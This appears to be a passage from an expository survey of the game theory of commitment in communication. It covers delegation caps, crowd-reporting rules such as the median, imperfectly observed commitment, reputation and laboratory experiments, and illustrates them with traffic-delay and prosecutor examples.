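Ball and Gao recount in *Benefiting from Bias* (2023) that Holmström introduced the problem in 1977 and proved that an unbroken range of actions is optimal in this uniform example. Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues proved in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* (2009) that a rule that uses chance cannot do better. Suppose the service lowers the average estimate by a small δ for states between 0 and t, to bring it closer to the truth. Drivers in those states would then claim slightly longer delays, and the service can deter them only by making the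 estimates for longer delays more erratic. The variance must be 2δm in each state m up to t, and at least 2δt in every state above t. With b = 0.1, the service gains less than 0.2δt from the lower estimates and loses more than δt from the variance.

### What the commitment contributes

The service does better than in the Nash equilibrium because it is bound by its rule, as a menu with only two estimates shows. In the Nash equilibrium, the service publishes 4.5 or 19.5 minutes. If it can commit, its best pair is 7.8 and 22.2, which moves the boundary between "light" and "heavy" from 9 minutes to 12 and lowers its cost from 0.0308 to 0.0257. After hearing "light", the service knows that the delay is between 0 and 12 minutes and would rather publish 6 than 7.8. If drivers expected that, more of them would say "heavy".

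Goltsman and colleagues also consider a neutral mediator who hears the driver's report and recommends an estimate that the service is free to reject. No such mediator can bring the service's mean squared error below b(1 − b)/3, which is 0.03 here. At this bias, such a mediator therefore barely reduces the error, while a binding rule removes more than 70% of it.

| Game at b = 0.1 | Service's cost | Driver's cost | Service's typical error |
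|---|---|---|---|
| Nash, two messages | 0.0308 | 0.0408 | 5.3 minutes |
| Driver leads | 0 | 0.0100 | 0 |
| Service leads | 0.0087 | 0.0027 | 2.8 minutes |

The driver and the service both do better when either one commits first than when neither does, but each does best when the other commits first, which Basar calls a stalemate. A driver who commits first reveals the truth and has to accept an accurate map, while a service that commits first has to accept most of her exaggeration.

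The stalemate depends on the size of the bias, b. The driver's loss is b² if she leads and 8b³/3 if she follows, so she prefers to follow only when b is below 3/8, or 11.25 minutes. With a larger bias, the cap is so low that she would rather lead, and the service also prefers that she lead. When the bias is 15 minutes or more, the service's best rule is to publish 15 whatever she reports.

### Other informants, other menus

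For other distributions of the state, Ball and Gao show that the cap must equal the average of the states in which the sender chooses it, provided that the distribution does not thin out too quickly. Under the uniform prior, the sender chooses the cap for delays from 24 to 30 minutes, so the cap is their average, 27. If short delays are the most likely, with a density that falls linearly to zero at 30 minutes, the cap is 24.

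An unbroken range remains optimal for many other preferences. In *Optimal delegation*, Alonso and Matouschek (2008) give conditions for this and show that they hold when the two players' interests are sufficiently aligned. Otherwise, the best menu may have a gap in the middle, and the sender may be worse off than if she had not been consulted.

Suppose a road authority wants the map to look calm, so its ideal estimate is 15 minutes plus a tenth of the difference between the true delay and 15. Without any reports, the service publishes 15, which suits the authority almost perfectly. If the service instead lets the authority choose only between 7.5 and 22.5, the authority picks 7.5 for short delays and 22.5 for long ones. The mean squared error from the service's ideal estimate falls from 75 square minutes to 18.75, while the error from the authority's ideal rises from 0.75 to 45.75. Melumad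 and Shibano (1991) showed in *Communication in Settings with No Transfers* that when the two parties disagree enough, communication can benefit the decision maker at the informed party's expense.

Gaps in the menu can also help when drivers must make an effort to measure the delay. A driver with a 3-minute bias who has not measured it would choose 18. Ball and Gao show that, when the bias is small, the best menu leaves out the estimates around this guess. This makes guessing less attractive, so the driver has more reason to measure the delay.

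When states are discrete, the service can use the gaps between them. If delays come in 10-minute steps, a driver with a 3-minute bias is honest even without a binding rule, so the rule adds nothing. Anesi and Seidmann find that with finitely many equally spaced states the sender never gets her ideal action, whereas in the continuous game she gets it whenever the delay is below 24 minutes.

When a service asks about two quantities, capping each one separately may not be the best rule. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022) gives a uniform example in which, for biases below one half, no closed convex set of permitted actions is optimal. A menu that sets a separate range for each quantity is such a set, so it is not optimal in this example.

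The designer may not know how likely the different states are. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) shows when such a designer can do best by drawing the cap at random, although randomizing does not help when the prior is known. *Random Cap* (2026) also finds that a random cap protects best against the worst case, but only for squared costs and a constant bias. If the bias varies with the state, the designer may have to randomize over a lower limit too.

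### Published formulas for a crowd

A traffic service usually hears from many drivers and publishes a single figure. Farokhi, Shames and Cantoni (2015), in *Promoting Truthful Behaviour in Participatory-Sensing Mechanisms*, study n informants who all know the true state m. Each wants the published figure to equal m plus a bias that only she knows. The receiver first announces its formula for the figure, and the informants then play a Nash game among themselves.

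Suppose the service publishes the average. If all the other drivers tell the truth, a driver who reports r moves the average from m to m + (r − m)/n. To move it by her full bias bᵢ, she reports

r = m + n·bᵢ.

Truth-telling is therefore not an equilibrium. If ten drivers each have a 10-minute delay and nine report it truthfully, the tenth, with a 3-minute bias, reports 40 minutes so that the map shows 13.

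If the biases are independent and symmetric around zero, there is an equilibrium in which every driver exaggerates in this way, and the published figure equals the truth plus the sum of all the biases. With a typical bias of 3 minutes, the typical error is 9.5 minutes with ten drivers and 95 minutes with a thousand, so each additional report makes the map less accurate.

A trimmed average removes the incentive to lie. The service discards the ℓ highest and ℓ lowest reports, with ℓ at least 1, and averages the rest. If everybody else reports m, a driver who reports anything higher or lower is at one end of the list, so the service discards her report and publishes m. She cannot gain by lying, so truth-telling is an equilibrium. The median is the trimmed average with the largest possible ℓ.

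The proof shows that honest reporting is an equilibrium, but not that it is the only one or the one drivers prefer. If every driver reports 15 minutes regardless of the delay, the service discards a lone honest report, so that is also an equilibrium. If all the drivers want the map to show 3 minutes too much, they can all report m + 3, and every one of them prefers this equilibrium to the honest one. When the service takes the median of an odd number of reports, a driver who knows the delay never loses by reporting her ideal figure instead of the truth, and she gains whenever her report is the median. Honest reporting is an equilibrium only because each driver is certain that the others are honest and exactly right.

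Measurement errors remove that certainty, because honest reports then differ and any one of them may be in the middle, where shifting it changes the result. Farokhi and colleagues prove that truth-telling is no longer an equilibrium for either the trimmed average or the median. They argue that under the median each driver will instead report her reading plus her bias, whatever the others do. If the biases and errors are independent and centred on zero, the median of these reports approaches the truth as the number of drivers grows. If the biases average 3 minutes, the median approaches the truth plus 3 minutes.

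The claim that a driver does best by adding exactly her bias to her reading, whatever the others report, is mistaken. Suppose the map shows the median of three reports, and two of them are 2 minutes above and 2 minutes below the true delay. The third driver wants the map to show 1 minute too much, and her reading is equally likely to be 2 minutes too high or 2 minutes too low. If she adds 1 minute, the median is either 2 minutes too high or 1 minute too low, which is 1.5 minutes from her target on average. If she adds 3 minutes, the median is either 2 minutes or 1 minute too high, which is 0.5 minutes from her target on average. The map shows her report only when it lies between the other two, so she can exaggerate beyond her bias with little risk. The result for large crowds may still hold, but it needs another proof.

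The median also uses honest information less efficiently than the average. For a large crowd with normally distributed reports, its squared error is about 57% higher. Farokhi and colleagues mention that a service could announce the median and secretly compute the average if its users interact with it too rarely to find out, but such a service has not committed to the rule it published.

### Groups that act together

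A single person can also control many reports, for example through fake accounts. Suppose a group submits k false reports and the rest are honest. If k is at most ℓ, the service discards every false report, whichever direction the group chooses, so the group can succeed only if k is greater than ℓ.

Suppose the service receives 100 reports and discards ten at each end. A group of ten cannot move the result. A group of eleven leaves one false report among the 80 it averages, which can raise the map's estimate by 3 minutes if that report is 240 minutes too high. Trimming more reports increases the size of group the service can withstand, up to 49 out of 100 when it uses the median. Farokhi and colleagues conclude that truth-telling remains an equilibrium under the median as long as no group has a majority.

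Drivers who act together could therefore act as the leader against a service that learns from their reports, but a group of the same size may gain nothing against a fixed median rule. The median does not give this protection when nearly all the drivers want the same distortion, because they can produce a false majority without coordinating.

### Recovering the state exactly

A service that minimizes squared error can tolerate small errors, but the receiver in Vora and Kulkarni's model wants to recover as many states as possible exactly. In their three-state example, the receiver gained by announcing that it would deliberately misinterpret one message, because this removed an answer that the sender would have used to lie.

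The general solution uses a graph with one point for each state. A link joins two states if a sender in either one would find it at least as good for the receiver to believe the other state as to believe the true one. The number of states the receiver can recover equals the size of the largest set of states with no links between them.

Vora and Kulkarni prove this in two steps. If two states are linked, a sender in one of them is willing to send the message meant for the other, so a receiver who prepares for the worst cannot count on recovering both. Conversely, the receiver can pick a set of states without links and announce that it will believe only messages that name a member of the set. It treats any other message as an error, which the sender wants to avoid. A sender whose state is in the set then strictly prefers naming that state to sending any other message.

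For long sequences of states, the number of sequences the same method recovers grows exponentially with length, except in some special cases. If the receiver can recover two of three states on one occasion, it can recover at least 1,024 of the 59,049 possible sequences over ten occasions. The exact growth rate is hard to compute in general. When the channel is noisy, the rate is limited by the smaller of what the sender can be made to reveal and what the channel can carry without error.

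Deori and Kulkarni found that such a receiver recovers at least as many states when he follows as when he leads. They illustrate the difference with three states arranged in a circle. The sender wants the receiver to believe 2 in state 0, 1 in state 2, and 0 in state 1. In each state, her least preferred answer is the one that is neither true nor her favorite. All three states are linked, so a receiver who leads can recover only one.

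If the sender leads, she could use one message for states 0 and 2, and the receiver would have to guess between them. She would like him to guess 2 in state 0, but that guess gains her nothing in state 2, and if he guesses 0 in state 2, she gets her worst outcome. A sender who expects the worse guess in each state prefers to reveal the state, so the receiver recovers all three states.

The general comparison follows from how a leading sender groups the states. She puts two states under one message only if she would accept the receiver mistaking either one for the other. No group can therefore contain two states from a set without links, so there are at least as many groups as states in the largest such set. The receiver recovers one state from each group, so he recovers at least that many states. The argument assumes that neither player randomizes. Deori and Kulkarni show that if the sender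 can randomize, she may have no best policy.

### Evidence that nobody can fake

The service gains by leading because it binds itself to estimates that it would later want to change. In some games, such a commitment doesn't help. *Evidence Games* (Hart, Kremer and Perry, 2015) compares a receiver who commits to a policy with one who decides after seeing the evidence, and gives conditions under which the outcomes are the same.

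In their example, a professor negotiates his salary with a dean, who wants to pay him what he is worth. With probability one half the professor has no evidence and is worth 60 on average. With probability one quarter he has good news, such as an accepted paper, and is worth 90. With probability one quarter he has bad news and is worth 30. He can hide evidence but cannot fake it.

Without commitment, a professor with good news shows it and gets 90. A professor with bad news hides it and looks the same as one who has no evidence. The dean pays 50 to everyone who shows nothing, because that is their average value.

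Suppose the dean could commit to a salary for each kind of evidence. To make professors reveal bad news, he would have to pay more for it than for silence. But professors with bad news are worth less than those without evidence, so he would do better to move the two salaries closer together until they were equal. The best common salary is 50, and he gains nothing by committing.

The equivalence needs four conditions:

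- Every agent, whatever he knows, prefers a higher reward.
- For any belief about the agent, the principal has a single best reward and does steadily worse as he moves away from it.
- An agent can always present all his evidence, and if he can pass for a second type who can pass for a third, he can pass for the third directly.
- The whole truth has a slight advantage, so that an agent who gains nothing by hiding evidence reveals it, and the principal takes unexpected evidence at face value.

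The last condition excludes equilibria in which the dean ignores evidence and nobody shows any. The first condition matters just as much. Suppose half the professors are worth 60 and have no evidence, and the other half are worth 30, have bad news, and want a salary as close as possible to 50 because higher pay brings unwanted duties. Without commitment, the dean pays everybody 45 and misses each professor's value by 15. If he can commit to paying 35 for bad news and 65 for silence, professors with bad news are willing to show it, and he misses by only 5.

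The driver with a constant bias is like this second group of professors, because the estimate she wants depends on the true delay. The professors in the main example are closer to a shopkeeper who always wants the highest possible estimate for a rival's street and can attach or withhold genuine photographs.

### A goal or a rule

When informants can send any message they like, the designer's choice depends mainly on whether the platform can learn how they report. At b = 0.1, a service that publishes the goal "smallest squared error" has an expected squared error of 0 if drivers lead, and 0.0308 if it cannot track their reporting and the players reach the best Nash equilibrium. The capped rule gives 0.0087 in either case. Publishing the goal is therefore better on average only if the chance that drivers lead is above 72%, or above 90% if failure means that nobody believes the reports.

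When the bias is small, the service does better by following the rule than by pursuing its goal uninformed. Its squared error in the Nash equilibrium is about b/3 for small b, while its squared error under the rule is less than b². With a bias of 18 seconds, or b = 0.01, the rule reduces the squared error by more than 95%.

The rule also requires less knowledge. The service needs to know the bias and the distribution of delays to choose the ideal cap, but with no cap its squared error is b² under any distribution. In the uniform example, any cap between 24 and 33 minutes does better than no cap, and a cap below 24 does worse. A designer who is unsure of the ideal cap is therefore safer setting it too high than too low.

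Drivers with a bias below 11.25 minutes prefer the platform's rule even to committing first themselves. This matters to a platform that depends on volunteers, who may stop reporting if the map's corrections cancel everything they hoped to achieve. A fixed rule also stops drivers from exploiting the service's one-month lag, as they did when they raised their padding every month.

A published median rule is attractive for a crowd if biases point in different directions and no group controls half the reports. If most drivers want the same distortion, the median will be distorted too, and a service with an independent measurement of delays would do better to estimate the distortion and subtract it. If informants can withhold evidence but not falsify it, and always want a higher estimate, the service can publish its goal and decide after it sees the evidence, because a binding rule would give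 the same result under the conditions of Hart and colleagues.

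## Testing whether the commitment holds

A service that publishes only its goal gets accurate reports from drivers who lead, but drivers lead only while they keep to their announced policy. A driver with a 3-minute bias (b = 0.1) who has promised honest reports can cut her cost from 9 to 0 by adding 3 minutes to a report, because the service publishes whatever she sends.

The sender can regret her promise without learning anything new, so the promise is time-inconsistent, like a government's promise of zero inflation. Anyone using a sender-led model should therefore ask how strongly the sender is tempted to break her promise and what stops her.

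To measure the sender's temptation to deviate in each state, the analyst holds the receiver's responses fixed and compares what the sender gets from the message her policy prescribes with the most she could get from any other message. The driver gains 9 for any delay up to 27 minutes. The prosecutor, whose investigation returns "guilty" for 60 defendants in 100, gains a conviction by lying about any of the other 40.

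If the gain is zero in every state, the policy is already part of a Nash equilibrium, so it makes no difference whether the commitment holds.

### A blurred view of the leader

Every Stackelberg model assumes that a leader moves first and that a follower sees the move perfectly. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even if the leader moves first, the slightest error in what the follower sees can remove the leader's advantage.

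Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, show why with a game in which a leading firm chooses a large or a normal output, and its rival then yields or holds firm. The leader's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Yield | Hold |
|---|---|---|
| **Large** | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| **Normal** | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

Normal gives the leader 1.60 more than Large whatever the rival does, so the only Nash equilibrium is Normal and Hold, where the leader gets 3.20. If the rival sees the leader's choice, the leader picks Large, the rival yields, and the leader gets 4.80.

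Now suppose the rival sees only a report of the leader's choice, and the report is wrong 1% of the time. If he is certain that the leader chooses Large, he will treat a report of "Normal" as an error and yield anyway. The report then has no effect on him, so the leader switches to Normal. For any error rate above zero, the only equilibrium without randomization is the Nash outcome.

The same reasoning applies to the driver. Suppose the service audits her reporting habits, and the audit is nearly always right. If the service is certain that she is honest, it will dismiss an audit that finds padding, so the audit gives her no reason not to pad her reports.

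Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that this conclusion depends on ruling out mixed strategies. With a 1% error rate, there is another equilibrium in which the leader chooses Large 99% of the time. A report of "Normal" is then equally likely to be true or false, so the rival is indifferent between yielding and not yielding. He yields after 49% of these reports and after every report of "Large". If the leader switched to Normal, the rival would yield about half as often, and the leader's loss from this would exactly cancel the gain of 1.60.

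The leader earns 4.78 in this equilibrium and keeps 99% of the value of commitment. If the error rate is 10%, the leader earns 4.60 and keeps 88%. The Nash outcome also remains an equilibrium. Van Damme and Hurkens use a theory of how rational players choose among equilibria to argue that players should settle on the one near the Stackelberg outcome.

Huck and Müller tested this with 120 economics students, who played the game for five rounds and never met the same opponent twice. With a 1% error rate, 19 of the 20 leaders chose Large in the last round. With a 10% error rate, 7 of 20 chose Large in the first round and 14 did in the last. In another session, which ran for ten rounds, 9 of 11 leaders chose Large in each of the last three rounds.

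Followers held firm after a report of "Large" in only 16 of 212 cases. They acted on the report, and the leaders learned that they would. This is strong evidence against Bagwell's prediction for experienced players. It is weaker evidence for the mixed equilibrium, because few followers saw a report of "Normal", and followers who simply trusted the report would behave in much the same way.

*Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) proves that, for all but exceptional payoffs, at least one leader-follower outcome survives small errors in observing the leaders' commitments, even with many leaders and followers.

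Checking may also cost money. A follower who is certain what the leader has done gains nothing by paying to look, and if the leader knows he won't look, she has no reason to act differently from a player in the Nash game. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, even a small cost of observing the leader gives the same equilibrium payoffs as if her action were invisible. The advantage of commitment returns if players make occasional mistakes but choose better options more often than worse ones. It can also survive if the follower can choose how precise a signal to buy. *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024) finds a mixed equilibrium in this setting that preserves the whole value of commitment.

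### A commitment that sometimes fails

The receiver may know the sender's policy exactly but doubt that she will follow it. Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2022) model this doubt in *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*. The sender announces a reporting policy that binds her with probability χ, which they call her credibility. Otherwise, she learns the state and sends any message she likes. The receiver cannot tell whether the policy was binding.

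The prosecutor needs the judge to be at least 50% sure of guilt. Whenever he is free to choose, he reports "guilty". With χ = 0.8, he falsely accuses 14 of the 70 innocent defendants in every 100 cases this way. The judge will still convict if there are no more than 30 false accusations, so the prosecutor commits to an investigation that wrongly accuses two innocent defendants in seven instead of three in seven. This adds 16 false accusations, and he wins 60% of cases as before.

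He can keep compensating in this way until χ falls to 4/7, at which point the investigation has to be completely honest. Below that, a "guilty" report leaves the judge less than half sure that the defendant is guilty, so she acquits everyone and his conviction rate drops from 60% to zero.

With more than two actions, the receiver can gain when the sender's commitment is weaker. In an example from Lipnowski and colleagues, a head of state wants a firm to invest as much as possible, and commissions a report on the economy from the central bank. The economy is equally likely to be good or bad, and the firm can invest 0, 1 or 2. Investing 2 earns 1 in a good economy and loses 1 in a bad one, while investing 1 earns 0.75 or loses 0.25. The firm therefore invests 2 if it is at least 75% sure that the economy is good, 0 if it is at least 75% sure that the economy is bad, and 1 otherwise.

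| Probability that the report is independent | Average investment | Firm's average profit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 0.25 |
| 3/4 | 1.50 | 0.25 |
| 2/3 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| Below 2/3 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

At 2/3, the leader has to commission a fully revealing report, because the firm won't otherwise believe good news that she might have planted. The firm therefore learns more than it would from a perfectly independent bank. Below 2/3, the firm ignores even a fully revealing report.

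The general solution caps the graph of the sender's payoff before drawing the concave envelope. The cap is the value of the messages she sends when she is free to choose, because she would switch to any message worth more to her. Lipnowski and colleagues prove that in every game where the sender can benefit from persuasion, her payoff drops suddenly at some prior and some level of credibility. But a drop right at full credibility happens only in exceptional cases, so a very small doubt about the commitment usually lowers her payoff very little.

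Min's *Bayesian persuasion under partial commitment* (2021) studies the same kind of failure when the sender has a constant bias and the state is uniformly distributed. Whatever the size of the bias, both players can do strictly better with partial commitment than with cheap talk, and better still with full commitment.

For example, a driver may want the map to show 20 minutes more than the true delay. Cheap talk conveys nothing at this bias, so the service publishes 15 minutes, and its typical error is 8.7 minutes. If a reporting policy instead binds her three-quarters of the time, she commits to report delays under 20 minutes exactly and to say "over 20" for longer ones. When the policy doesn't bind her, she says "over 20" whatever the delay.

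The service hears "over 20" half the time. In half of those cases the policy produced the message, and the average delay is 25 minutes. In the other half the sender chose it freely, and the average delay is 15 minutes. The service therefore publishes 20, and its typical error falls to 5.8 minutes. This may not be her best policy, but it reduces her expected loss by the same amount as the service's.

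### Checking how often each message arrives

A receiver who cannot inspect individual reports may still know how often each one should appear. For instance, an employer can see what share of a school's students get top grades. Lin and Liu (2022), in *Credible Persuasion*, call a disclosure policy credible if the sender cannot profit by swapping messages between states while keeping the frequency of each message unchanged.

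Honest reporting passes this test for the driver, whatever her bias, so she keeps the whole value of commitment. If she exchanges the reports for a 10-minute and a 20-minute delay, the first estimate is 10 minutes too high and the second 10 minutes too low. With b = 3, her total cost over the two days rises from 18 to 218. She would like to add 3 minutes to every report, but that would change the frequencies of the reports, raising their average from 15 minutes to 18.

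The prosecutor also keeps his commitment, because he cares only about the number of convictions and swapping two defendants' results does not change that number. Lin and Liu prove that every disclosure policy is credible when the sender's payoff does not depend on the state.

The used-car market is different. Suppose half of a dealer's cars are good, worth 10 to buyers and 8 to him, and the others are bad, worth 2 to buyers and 1 to him. Honest labels would earn him 2 on each good car and 1 on each bad one. If he swapped the labels, he would earn 9 on each bad car and keep the good ones. Buyers would see the same number of "good" labels either way, so they cannot trust the labels. Lin and Liu show that in such a market the seller cannot credibly disclose any useful information.

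Jain (2026), in *Dynamic Cheap Talk without Feedback*, derives the rule on frequencies from repeated meetings in which the sender never learns what the receiver did and the receiver never learns the state. The receiver divides time into long blocks and sets a quota for each message. Once the sender has used up a message's quota, the receiver responds to that message as if it were another one with quota remaining.

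Jain proves that a patient sender whose payoff depends only on the action can get her full persuasion payoff this way. But the result depends on an equilibrium concept that allows arbitrarily small mistakes. Suppose the judge expects 600 "guilty" reports in a block of 1,000 cases. If the prosecutor has already reported "innocent" 400 times, the judge has to convict everyone who remains, including defendants she believes are innocent. Such cases are a small share of a long block, so she loses little on average, but it is hard to imagine a judge convicting them. Jain notes that the result fails if the receiver must act sensibly after every history. Kuvalekar, Lipnowski and Ramos showed that repetition then adds nothing for this kind of sender when states are independent over time.

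### Reputation

If the receiver eventually learns the true state, he can also punish lies. Suppose a driver reports every day, and the service finds out each evening what the delay was. It publishes her reports until it catches a lie, and from then on the two play the "light" and "heavy" equilibrium. A lie gains her 9 today, and raises her expected cost by 27.75 on every later day. If δ is the weight she puts on tomorrow relative to today, she stays honest as long as

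9 ≤ 27.75 × δ/(1 − δ),

which means that δ must be at least 0.245. Most people who use the service regularly would meet that condition. If the service catches only one lie in twenty, δ must be at least 0.87.

Reputation works less well for a policy that randomizes. Suppose the prosecutor meets a new judge in each case, and each judge knows his earlier reports and who was guilty. To win 60% of cases, he has to accuse three in seven innocent defendants, chosen at random. After a false accusation, nobody can tell whether he followed the policy or lied. Judges therefore have to trust him less after every false accusation, or he would accuse everyone.

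The loss of trust must be large enough to make the prosecutor indifferent between accusing an innocent defendant and clearing one. His long-run payoff then cannot exceed the 30% conviction rate he would get by clearing every innocent defendant. He can reach that rate by being honest if his δ is at least 0.77. Reputation therefore gives the driver the full benefit of commitment, but it gives the prosecutor at most half of his.

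The low-regret judge described earlier let the prosecutor win at least 55%, because she responded to his average record and did not punish individual errors. Arieli and Stewart cite Best and Quigley (2024) among the papers showing that a sender who cares about her reputation can get the persuasion payoff, at least approximately and under some conditions. Jain mentions coarse summaries of past play as one mechanism in this literature. A judge who sees only a summary cannot react to each false accusation, so the prosecutor need not lose trust every time his policy produces one.

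### Evidence, coarse information and contracts

Sometimes a sender does as well without committing to a disclosure policy, like the drug company that can hide trials but not fake them. In an example from Arieli and Stewart, a new product is equally likely to be good or bad, and customers adopt it only if they are at least 75% sure it is good. A seller with full commitment would use a test that passes every good product and a third of the bad ones, so customers would adopt two thirds of the time. Suppose instead that she can't commit to a disclosure policy, and that she can run one trial with probability one half, two with probability one quarter, three with probability one eighth, and so on. In equilibrium, each trial passes every good product and 20% of bad ones, and she shows a single pass if she gets one. Across all her trials, a bad product gets at least one pass a third of the time,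 so customers adopt as often as under full commitment.

Because she can repeat the trial, a bad product still gets a pass a third of the time. If customers knew she had run only one trial with these error rates, a pass would make them 83% sure the product is good. But they know she may have hidden failures, so they are only 75% sure, which is just enough.

Arieli and Stewart's general result requires that the sender can always run at least one experiment. It also requires that the receiver can punish her with an action that is optimal under some belief and that she never prefers to the actions she gets under full commitment. Such an action always exists if the sender cares only about what the receiver does. The receiver takes it when the sender discloses something unexpected, such as a trial with a more lenient design. The argument also needs customers to know how many trials a seller is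 likely to have run, which is demanding in practice. Arieli and Stewart point to a related model, with a stricter equilibrium concept, in which the sender sometimes cannot get her full-commitment payoff.

A sender can also become more believable by knowing less. *Persuasion without ex-post commitment* (Kreutzkamp and Lou, 2025) models a sender who can commit to a source of information but not to reporting truthfully what she learns from it. Better information lets her say more but makes her less credible, so she sometimes does best with an imperfect source.

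Suppose the driver relies on a device that tells her only which of five 6-minute bands the delay falls in. If she reports the band honestly, the service publishes its midpoint. She wants the estimate to be 3 minutes higher, but claiming the next band up would raise it by 6, so she is exactly indifferent between honesty and that lie. If she is honest, her expected cost is 12, compared with 36.75 in the best Nash equilibrium and 9 if she leads, so she keeps 89% of the value of commitment. With four bands, she strictly prefers to be honest and her cost is 13.7. In either case, the service has to be sure that she has no better source, such as a clock.

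Players can also commit through contracts, if a court can verify the state afterwards. *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (Geffner, 2026) lets the players commit to payments that depend on the state and the receiver's action. They can promise to pay each other, as with a refund, or to destroy the money.

A shopkeeper sells a product that is sound with probability 0.3. The customer buys if it is at least 50% likely to be sound, and the shopkeeper gains 1 from a sale. If he promises to forfeit more than 1 whenever he sells a defective product, he will recommend only sound ones, and he sells 30% of the time. He can do better by publicly committing to a lottery that gives him a contract with the penalty with probability 4/7 and one without it with probability 3/7. Only the shopkeeper sees which contract he has drawn.

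The shopkeeper then recommends a defective product three times in seven, as often as the prosecutor accuses an innocent defendant. The customer is willing to buy, and the shopkeeper sells 60% of the time. He never pays the penalty, because he never recommends a defective product when the penalty applies. Geffner proves that with such lotteries, payments that destroy money are enough to reach the persuasion payoff for any finite number of actions. The random draw replaces the random disclosure policy and is easier to enforce, because the contract records the result.

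The order in which the players commit to payments also matters. If the sender commits first, the sum of their payoffs is at least what the best single action would give without communication. If the receiver commits first, some equilibrium always maximizes this sum, but others may be worse than any equilibrium in the game without payments.

For the prosecutor, who wins 60% of cases with full commitment and none with cheap talk, these models give the following results.

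| What the judge can rely on | Highest conviction rate |
|---|---|
| An announced investigation that binds him with probability χ | 60% if χ is at least 4/7, otherwise 0% |
| The share of "guilty" reports over many cases | 60% |
| The truth about each past case, with a new judge every time | 30% |
| The fact that every disclosed result is genuine, but not the number he hid | 60% |
| Enforceable penalties in a contract drawn by lottery | 60% |

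All these figures assume that the judge does whatever is best for her after each report. *Information Bargaining* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a receiver who meets the same sender repeatedly might bargain instead. The judge is right in 70% of cases whether or not she listens to the prosecutor, so she loses nothing by announcing that she will ignore him until he provides a more revealing investigation. If he believes her, he will accept even full disclosure, since a 30% conviction rate is better than none. Lin and colleagues expect such bargaining when the receiver knows the sender's payoff and the sender has no way to secure the first move. They checked their framework by having two language models, GPT-o3 and DeepSeek-R1, compute equilibria. The answers agreed with the framework, which supports its calculations more than any claim about how people bargain.

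### What people do with commitment

Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2019), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, ran the prosecutor's game as a laboratory experiment and varied how often the commitment held. A computer drew a ball from an urn with one red ball and two blue ones. The receiver earned $2 for guessing the ball's colour correctly, and the sender earned $2 whenever the receiver guessed red.

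The sender first chose a public plan that gave the probability of each message for each colour of ball. She then saw the ball's colour and could secretly revise the plan for that colour. The computer used the original plan with probability 20%, 80% or 100%, depending on the group. In half the groups she could lie, and in the others she could withhold the colour but not misstate it. The 384 New York University students played 25 rounds with changing partners, and the analysis used the last ten.

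To measure how much senders revealed, the researchers calculated the correlation between the ball's colour and the guess a perfectly rational receiver would make. A correlation of 1 means the sender revealed everything, and 0 means she revealed nothing useful.

| | Plan binds 20% of the time | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender can lie: predicted | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Sender can lie: observed | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
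| Sender can only withhold: predicted | 1 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Sender can only withhold: observed | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.77 |

Commitment should have opposite effects on how much a sender reveals, depending on whether she can lie or only withhold. A sender who can lie needs commitment to say anything believable. If she can only withhold, then without commitment she will always show a red ball, so receivers take silence to mean the ball is blue. Commitment lets her stay silent about some red balls, which makes silence persuasive.

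The results moved in the predicted directions. When senders could lie and the plan bound them 80% of the time, the correlation was 0.43 for their public plans and 0.02 for their secret revisions. They announced informative plans, but when they could revise them, they said "red" whatever the colour. Receivers understood this, and responded strongly to the announced plan when it always applied but hardly at all when it applied one time in five.

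But the effects were smaller than predicted, and the two rules gave very different results even with full commitment, where in theory they should coincide. Fréchette and colleagues attribute much of the gap to "commitment blindness", meaning that some senders behave as though they had no commitment. Where senders could lie and the plan held 80% of the time, the sender said "red" for every ball in about 30% of the observed strategies, even in the public plan. Another 46% came close to the equilibrium. Where senders could only withhold, about a third of the strategies were blind in the corresponding way, and those senders revealed almost everything.

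A dislike of lying cannot explain this pattern, because it would make senders who can lie more informative than predicted, and they were less informative. Receivers' mistakes do not explain it either. Receivers became more willing to guess red as the evidence grew stronger, without switching sharply at 50%. Against such receivers, the most profitable plan for a sender who could lie had a correlation of about 0.60, which is more informative than the theory predicts.

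The version published in 2022 reaches the same main conclusions. Because the computer enforced every plan, the experiment shows whether people take advantage of a commitment, but not whether they would keep one without enforcement. A drug company that decides which trials to submit has more freedom than these senders did. Degan, Li and Xie studied that kind of selective disclosure in a 2023 experiment.
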